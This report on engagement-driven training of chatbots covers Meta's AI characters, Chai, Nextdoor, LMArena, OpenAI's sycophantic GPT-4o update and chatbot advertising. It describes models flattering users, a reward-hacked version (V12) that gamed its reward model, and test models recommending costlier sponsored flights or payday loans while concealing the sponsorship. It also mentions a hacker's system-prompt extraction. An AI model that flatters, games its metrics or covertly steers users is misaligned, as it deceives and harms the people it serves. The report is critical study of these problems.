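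The team responded by treating a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aiming for about 60%. According to the paper, V13 to V15 stayed within this limit, but V14's rate on user prompts is listed as 68.1% in the appendix, and V14 was among the most successful versions. V11 also exceeded the limit. The gap between the two rates looks like a more useful warning sign, since it was 27 percentage points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But any such rule is a guess, because there was only one clear failure.

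The live test did catch the problem. A firm that relied on its reward model alone would have counted V12 as a success.

### Emojis, lists and "OMG"

Optimisation changed the characters' style as well as their appeal. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. The share with bulleted or numbered lists rose from 1% in V8 to 13% in V15. At one point, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. Engineers wrote a program to remove overused phrases from the training data, and repetition fell by 60%.

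They also tried to stop reward models from learning such habits by leaving out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. This precaution can't prevent all imitation. In one experiment, the engineers deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model had picked up the habit from earlier turns of the conversations in its prompts.

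Once a mannerism is common in logged conversations, it can spread through later training even if nobody prefers it. If a style becomes more common after preference training, that is therefore weak evidence that users wanted it.

It is unclear how common emojis became in practice. The paper's main text describes "aggressive emoji usage" in V12 and a later correction. Its appendix reports emojis in 16.7% of V12's replies, a lower share than in V1, and gives no figures for later versions.

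Other skills got worse. V7 solved 50.5% of problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general model it came from. Later versions recovered some of the loss, and V14 solved 58.7%. But characters followed their instructions much better. The share of replies that broke a character's description fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

### Why annotators outranked users

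Meta had millions of conversations showing what users did, yet the main reward came from paid annotators. Nie and colleagues found that models trained on users' behaviour learned the wrong lessons:

- Users rarely approve of a clarifying question but often approve of the final answer that it made possible. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up arrive at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to value flattery.
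- Approval rates differ between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict them by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- A user who is already happy may approve of whatever comes next, and the model credits the latest reply.

The team therefore only used these signals to help choose replies for the training data, by predicting whether users would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up. This influences the model less strongly than reinforcement learning can. Choosing one of k candidates makes any given reply at most k times as likely as before, but reinforcement learning has no such limit and can teach the model to give replies it would almost never have written.

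The Meta researchers working on a different assistant did use heart reactions as a direct reward. The two teams disagreed about method but saw much the same danger.

Annotators are easier to control, but their judgments are not a reliable measure of quality either, because people differ on what is engaging. In one experiment, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but barely improved it on pairs judged by a single annotator. The models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the rankings in the latest batch from that period but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. Tastes may have shifted, or the characters and conversations may have changed, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

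Meta's training was engagement-driven even though it used annotators. Meta asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, and it chose training methods based partly on their effect on engagement.

### Longer chats or more return visits

Three years earlier, Chai Research took the opposite approach and learned directly from users' behaviour. On its app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a small open model. They had tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, and a reward model selected the one the user saw. They did not train the chatbot itself any further.

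The researchers compared different targets for the reward model. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a further version whether both would happen. In a 30-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users, the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model were:

| The reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
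|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The training target that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between being unable to stop and deciding to come back. It is also the best evidence here from live users that the choice of signal matters, because a firm that looked only at conversation length would have picked the version that kept the fewest users. Higher retention doesn't prove that users were better off, since habit can also bring people back.

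Irvine and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation length rose by up to 70%. The largest gain in their tables is about 51%, though one experiment described in the text reached 54%. The paper has several unfilled placeholders for results, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The figures are also all relative, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10.

A later Chai study raised engagement without training on any new preferences. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the app pick one of three small models at random for each reply. Because each model's input included the others' replies, their styles mixed within a conversation. Users engaged with this blend more than with any of the three alone, and more than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The researchers credit the diversity of the replies. If they are right, users can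 engage more when replies vary, but the study didn't measure diversity, and the small models had been tuned for this kind of chat. The paper also gives two figures for the group size, 10,000 users in the text and 5,000 in a caption.

### Clicks on emails and advertisements

On Nextdoor, users' clicks at first favoured human writing. The network emails its members individual posts by their neighbours, and it had always used each post's opening words as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write more appealing subject lines. For a post about a petition in Papillion, Nebraska, it wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This drew 56% as many clicks as the post's opening words, and the researchers thought it read like marketing.

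They then trained a reward model on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines whose click rates differed clearly, and let it choose between the neighbour's words and ChatGPT's. Compared with the old method, visits changed as follows:

- ChatGPT wrote the line: −6.5%
- ChatGPT extracted a line from the post: −2.8%
- The reward model chose between the extracted line and the opening words: +1%

Weekly users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The gain came largely from replacing greetings with news. In one case, the opening words were "Good morning neighbors", and the winning line said that the writer's boyfriend had left and taken the only car. The reward model was trained on clicks, though Zeng and colleagues regard it as a guard against clickbait. They report no test of whether readers found the emails worth opening.

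The method doesn't automatically work for other kinds of messages. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same firm, reports that people opened phone notifications with generated text 6% to 14% less often than ordinary ones, and that generated invitations didn't bring in more new members. Neither trial used a reward model, so both results support the view that a general chatbot doesn't write engagingly for a particular audience until somebody selects its output for engagement.

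*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used click data to train a model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. Advertisers had long tried several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could see which wording drew more clicks. Engineers trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the text generator to score well. They subtracted a length penalty from the score because the generator otherwise wrote too much.

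For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, which is like getting 320 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 300. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the models were equally effective, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is less so. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

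In this loop, advertisers decide which texts to run and the public decides which to click. Clicks are only a proxy even for what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a stable signal. El and Zou's simulated shoppers rewarded pitches with invented details. A higher click rate can't show whether real viewers did the same, because a false claim may draw a click as easily as a true one.

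### A public vote on style

Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking. Developers advertise high rankings, so the votes can influence which models they release. OpenAI also runs side-by-side comparisons in ChatGPT but does not publish a ranking from them.

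Voters reward more than correctness. They tend to favour longer answers and, to a smaller extent, headings, lists and bold type. They also favour agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in the site's data. In 2024 LMArena introduced "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(difference in strength + effect of style))).

Suppose two models are equally strong but A's extra length is worth 0.25. A then wins 56% of votes, and the corrected ranking attributes the extra wins to length and ranks the models equally. The correction is imperfect because some long answers win by containing more information, and because a formula that measures length and formatting doesn't remove the advantage of charm or flattery.

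The incentive became visible in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and advertised second place on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, but it was not the model Meta offered for download. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published a sample of the votes and added the public version, which ranked around thirtieth. The episode shows how much a developer can gain by tuning for voters' taste, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

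Later that month, Singh and colleagues from the AI company Cohere and several universities criticised the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the Llama 4 release, and argued that large firms could try many models and publish only the best score. Even if 27 models were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The group also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, training on such data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

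LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that the related test used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts instead of live voters. The second point is fair and weakens the claim about training. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard. Votes cast after a model's release can correct a lucky score from private testing, but they don't undo the selection, because the firm still releases the variant that visitors liked best after a short exchange.

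### Wellbeing, time and other people

The firms counted messages, active days, return visits and clicks. Meta describes its characters as serving entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but none of the measures in the CharacterFlywheel paper records whether users felt better, slept less or wished they had spent the evening differently. The firms could easily have checked whether heavier use came with any benefit by giving both groups in each test a short survey.

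Meta's tests also miss part of the effect because the control group used the previous version, which had been through the same kind of training. Each test therefore measured the effect of only one more step of optimisation. To measure the cumulative effect on users, Meta would have to compare them with similar people who had kept an early version or had no characters at all.

Seven days is also too short to separate novelty from lasting appeal or to see habits form. The length of a test seems to matter, since the retention advantage in Chai's test kept growing over its 30 days. Even a month is too short to show much about whether people's tastes or ways of writing change, and neither firm looked for such changes.

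Randomised tests reveal least about effects on people outside them. If a better-written advertisement draws a click that a competitor would otherwise have had, the test records a gain even though total clicks may not have changed. Nextdoor's figures don't include effects on a neighbour whose bad news becomes a subject line, and tests of chatbot characters don't count a friend who gets fewer messages because someone is talking to a character. The tests also miss changes in cultural variety because they measure each user separately. A version that gave millions of users the same jokes and turns of phrase would pass every one of these tests if each user chatted a little more.

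## The GPT-4o case: company documents and reporting

A live test also favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and the update made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The surviving record covers users' ratings, training, testing, the release decision, the public's reaction and the models that followed.

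OpenAI's fullest account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Two newspaper articles add the accounts of insiders. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the *New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes an internal memo and unnamed people who had worked on the model. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, and insiders may have wanted to show that they had seen it coming, so the facts on which both agree are more reliable than those that only one side reports.

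### Millions of comparisons a day

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries on the record that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, within months of the chatbot's launch, to track how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. Some of his colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

Citing unnamed people involved in the training, Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of users' preferences. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person described training a model to share users' preferences and then using it in an algorithm to "max out the score". That sounds like a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, but the newspaper gives no technical details.

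Early versions that relied heavily on this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously on LMArena, the public voting site, did far better than expected. The training also raised the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that this was a "wow" bump, not merely a statistically significant one. The remark suggests a controlled comparison, but the reporters describe none and give no figure. GPT-4o also handled speech and images, so a rise in use after its release would not by itself show what the preference training contributed.

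OpenAI's own records support part of this account. Its *Model Release Notes* report that in August 2024 the company updated GPT-4o to a version that users tended to prefer in experiments. OpenAI admitted there that it could not say exactly how the replies differed. A firm that selects versions this way can learn which one users prefer without learning why, so flattery can become more common even if no one at the firm asks for it.

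According to Schechner and colleagues, some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because users liked the results.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

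Engineers produced many candidate versions and put the few that scored best on intelligence and safety into a live test. Insiders called the winner "HH". A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, named Model Behavior, then tried it out in what the company calls a "vibe check". The published accounts of what followed overlap, but they are not identical:

| | OpenAI's statement | Employees' accounts in the *New York Times* |
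|---|---|---|
| Live test | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |
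| Decision | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over the team's impression |
| Cause | Several changes together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |

Both accounts agree on the decision, which OpenAI admits against its own interest, but they differ on how clear the warning was. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, and OpenAI's statement is true only of the formal test results. OpenAI also concedes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet its pre-release checks included no test for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

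Another reason the live test was a poor safeguard is that OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to earn. The results would have been good whether the answers had become more useful or only more pleasing.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

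That earlier version, from late March, had problems too. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, and report that OpenAI didn't roll back further because it wanted to keep the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

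### How much the new reward explains

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it was more cautious in a longer statement, writing that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores a candid answer 20 points higher than a flattering one.

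- The new thumbs-up reward gives the flattering answer 16 points more. Added alone, it leaves the candid answer 4 points ahead.
- A memory feature makes flattery more personal and more convincing, which cuts the candid answer's lead under the main reward from 20 points to 14. Added alone, it also leaves the candid answer ahead.
- With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 2 points.

Removing either change would restore candour, so it makes little sense to ask which caused most of the flattery. To find out how the real changes interacted, OpenAI would have to train the model with every combination of them, which would mean eight versions for three changes. The company has the means to do this, but in its statement it reports only an "early assessment".

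Altman thought the model was too sycophantic before April, so the March version is evidence that the new reward was not the only cause. The side-by-side comparisons may already have been making the model more sycophantic, as the *Journal*'s sources imply. It is also unclear how new the thumbs-up signal was. OpenAI described such ratings as a regular part of training in its first post but called the reward an addition in its longer statement. Both descriptions could be true if the company had previously used the ratings differently.

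The system prompt is another possible cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the April update, and that it told the model to "match the user's vibe". The hacker is the only source for this text. OpenAI says that its change to the prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm, which shows that instructions could restrain the flattery, but not that the earlier instructions caused it.

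In Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), the AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello says models are agreeable because they learn from text written by people, who like to please each other and write accordingly. This may well explain why chatbots flatter at all, and it fits the evidence that models can become agreeable without preference training. It explains the sudden change in April less well, unless the fresher data differed greatly from the old.

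Training on users' approval probably contributed to the flattery. OpenAI and its employees say it did, and the laboratory experiments show that such training can have this effect. We don't know how much it contributed.

### Return visits as a measure of success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to something useful. It also said that helpful answers lead people to subscribe for the long term, and that its goals therefore align with theirs. That month, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

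Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports preferring return visits to minutes of use as a measure, but HH reportedly did well on return visits. People can deliberately return to a chatbot that admires their ideas, so measuring retention did not protect OpenAI from the mistake it was trying to avoid.

A retention metric also counts users in serious trouble as successes if they keep coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described users who returned every day for many hours. Some of these people might have fallen ill anyway, so the cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

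Average results from a live test can miss harm to a small group of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about 7 people in the first group and 15 in the second. Even if a new version affected all of them badly, the average would hardly change. Among 800 million weekly users, the same percentages amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

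OpenAI has said that it wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment.

### The protest over GPT-5

A few days after that statement, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and cut off access to GPT-4o. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters that the company had "screwed some things up" by assuming almost everyone would welcome an upgrade. He also said that only a very small percentage of users had one-sided emotional relationships with a model.

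The August protests don't show that the users who complained about flattery in April wanted it back. The two groups may have consisted largely of different people, and neither was a random sample. OpenAI had also withdrawn the April update long before, so the protesters were asking for a less extreme version of GPT-4o. Their reasons varied as well. When OpenAI later announced the model's retirement, it said that some subscribers needed time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). People can want a warm tone without wanting flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan.

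OpenAI says that feedback from the protest "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose users can choose styles such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Investing.com's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 followed complaints that GPT-5 was stiff. A minority's attachment to one model's manner thus changed what everyone else received, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it made these changes through preference training or design decisions.

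The style settings could help preserve variety, as Castro and colleagues' model predicts, but they also let users who like agreement ask for more of it.

### "Code red" and user signals

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

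In the same month, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A new section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. This rule could conflict with the growth target, since some people return because they have become reliant. OpenAI had promised in May to block a launch over such problems even if A/B tests looked good. The release notes mention no launch blocked for sycophancy, though a blocked launch might leave no public trace. They do record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected more content flags.

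On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *OpenAI's Altman declares 'code red' to better ChatGPT* (Jin, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on the memo, says that he wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability and would delay other products. OpenAI executives have publicly confirmed the code red. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference (Fortune, 2025) that it was meant to speed up improvement in selected areas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses such declarations whenever it wants to concentrate on one goal.

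In the memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and, according to Schechner and colleagues, gave reaching the top of the LMArena ranking as an example of the goal. The reporters interpret the phrase as a call to rely more on sources such as one-click feedback, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They add that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now gain the benefits.

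"Better use" could mean something milder, such as filtering the signals more carefully or combining them with other evidence. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful. But it did not publish how much weight it gives each of these inputs. Experts had also reviewed the April update, and OpenAI put the live test results above their doubts, so expert review offers protection only if the experts can stop a release.

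Short-term revenue alone doesn't explain the memo either. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which cites the news site The Information, Altman also asked staff to delay work on advertising. He was willing to postpone a source of income to keep users from leaving for competitors. When OpenAI announced advertising tests in January 2026, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

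### Retirement and later changes

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business customers could still use it in their customised chatbots until April. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Some of them tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for programmers, where it remained available.

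The 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small share, which suggests that most subscribers either liked the newer models well enough or never changed the default.

Several later updates reduced habits that seem designed to keep a conversation going. In March 2026 OpenAI cut back on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model introduced in May asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI has not explained how the teasers arose. Training a model on whether users reply would naturally produce them, but a model could also have learned them from advertising and online articles.

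OpenAI also used feedback for the May update in a way less likely to encourage flattery. It tested the model on difficult conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. The company can check a reported error, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the user was pleased.

Personalisation has expanded. The May model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. This could bring back some of the earlier sycophancy. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test with user profiles gives further reason for concern. OpenAI has added a control that shows users some of the information behind a personalised answer.

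OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, describes a test of how models handle realistic conversations about mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI also claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers have also found progress. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

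These findings concern vulnerable users more than everyday flattery. Users disagree about whether ChatGPT still overpraises a poem or a business plan. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When she claimed the opposite in a new chat, it answered "Broadly, yes". This was a single informal trial, and the second claim may be better supported.

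OpenAI promised in April 2025 to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It does not explain in its release notes up to May 2026, or in its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, how it measures that satisfaction or how much user feedback now counts in training.

### Incentives without a bad motive

Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in May 2025 that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Cortés-Rello sees no evidence that anyone designed the models to keep users hooked. Much of what both say is consistent with the record. OpenAI trained on approval, compared versions by approval and use, and released the version that did best despite its testers' doubts. This process can select for flattery even if everyone involved wants a useful product.

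For the same reason, the April decision is weak evidence about the profit motive. A charity that judged its chatbot by users' ratings could have made the same mistake. The October 2025 growth target is more clearly commercial, because Turley tied it to competition, but nobody has shown that it made the models more flattering. To isolate the effect of commercial pressure, researchers would need to compare OpenAI with a similar developer that didn't depend on growth, or compare OpenAI's decisions under high and low pressure.

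Commercial pressure also worked against flattery. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because it embarrassed the company, which has since faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. But flattery embarrasses a company only when people notice it. The public noticed it in the April update because the praise was ridiculous, while OpenAI was able to bring back the slightly less flattering March version.

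Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to how often this kind of selection happens. OpenAI could measure it directly by running a sycophancy test on every version it has tested live since 2024. If the winning versions were regularly more flattering than the ones they beat, the April update was an extreme case of a general tendency; otherwise, it was closer to an accident.

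## Advertising, companion apps, feeds and creator payments

Altman's "code red" memo briefly delayed work on advertising. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in the United States to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

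Advertising gives a firm a reason to care what its chatbot recommends as well as how long people use it. Related pressures affect companion apps, social media feeds and people who earn money by posting AI-made songs, books and pictures. In each market, outsiders can observe part of the link between revenue and what people see.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery service. Ads carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI says it shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad, but they can't read the conversations. OpenAI's central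 promise is that ads do not influence the answers.

OpenAI's advertising business is growing quickly but is still a small part of its revenue. In August it reached a rate of $1 billion a year, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* puts at nearly 2.5% of the company's total. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI is on track to book $2.5 billion in ads this year. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Werbegeschäft von OpenAI wächst* thinks it may miss that target, and the August rate of about $83 million a month supports his view. Even if ads had earned that much every month since February, they would have to bring in nearly six times as much in each of the last four months of the year. Bookings can include campaigns that run later, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also has a reason to want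 the higher figure because it is preparing to go public.

As ChatGPT has grown, the line between ads and answers has become harder to define. In September OpenAI began testing "sponsored agents", which are chatbots run on behalf of a business. Users can talk to one after they respond to an ad. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents are labelled and stay separate from the user's original chat. Advertisers can also let OpenAI's software adapt their headlines to the conversation. An ad adapted this way will read more like a continuation of the answer, even in its own box.

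OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This is weak evidence that ads don't influence the answers, because users may not notice when a chatbot steers them. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Outside researchers could therefore run a better test by asking the same questions on free accounts with and without ads and comparing which brands the answers recommend. This would detect any direct influence of ads on answers, but it would miss a change that affected everyone, such as training all versions of the model on data about which answers precede a click.

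### Meta and Anthropic

Meta earns advertising money from its chatbots without putting ads in the conversation. Since December 2025 it has used what people tell its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its other services, though not in every country. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way. The practice doesn't change the chatbot's answers, but longer and more personal conversations give Meta more information for choosing ads and posts, and the company already trains its AI characters for engagement.

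Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads, and it mocked chatbot advertising in a Super Bowl commercial. It said it would explain its reasons if it later changed the policy. Forgoing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic relies more on business customers and has fewer free users. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's revenue for the June quarter at $11.6 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's example shows that a large AI firm can do without advertising, but it doesn't establish that a free service for hundreds of millions of people could.

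*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed official documents and found no description of paid advertising inside Google's Gemini app, Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat. It also found no public documentation of a working product that auctions ad placements within generated text. Firms have so far adapted existing online advertising systems.

### When a model has instructions to sell

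Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when a firm asks them to favour sponsors. They had 23 models act as booking agents for a travel site. Hidden instructions suggested, but did not require, that the agent favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost little more than half as much.

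Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Many also failed to mention the sponsorship, including Claude 4.5 Opus, which left it out of 98% of the replies where the researchers checked for it.

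*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models and the two original models that were still available. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, so the finding isn't limited to the original models. The exact rates are less reliable. In an early run, the model that judged the replies ran out of room to answer, and the measured rate was 4.7%. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original paper's figures, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

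When instructed to promote payday lenders, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress. The researchers counted any reply that contained certain words, including "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also have counted. They put this error below 2% after reading 30 replies, but that sample is too small to establish this, because even if none of the 30 had been a warning, the true rate could have been as high as 10%.

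Users could protect themselves simply by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify. But people will ask for one only if they suspect that they need it.

These experiments show that a firm can make a fairly neutral AI adviser favour sponsors by adding one sentence to its hidden instructions, without retraining it. They don't show that training for revenue made the models favour sponsors. Developers teach models to follow the instructions of the business that deploys them, and most of these models did. The experiments also don't test ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI says have no influence on the answers.

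### How well a chatbot sells

A firm gains from such instructions only if customers go along with them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured.

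| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
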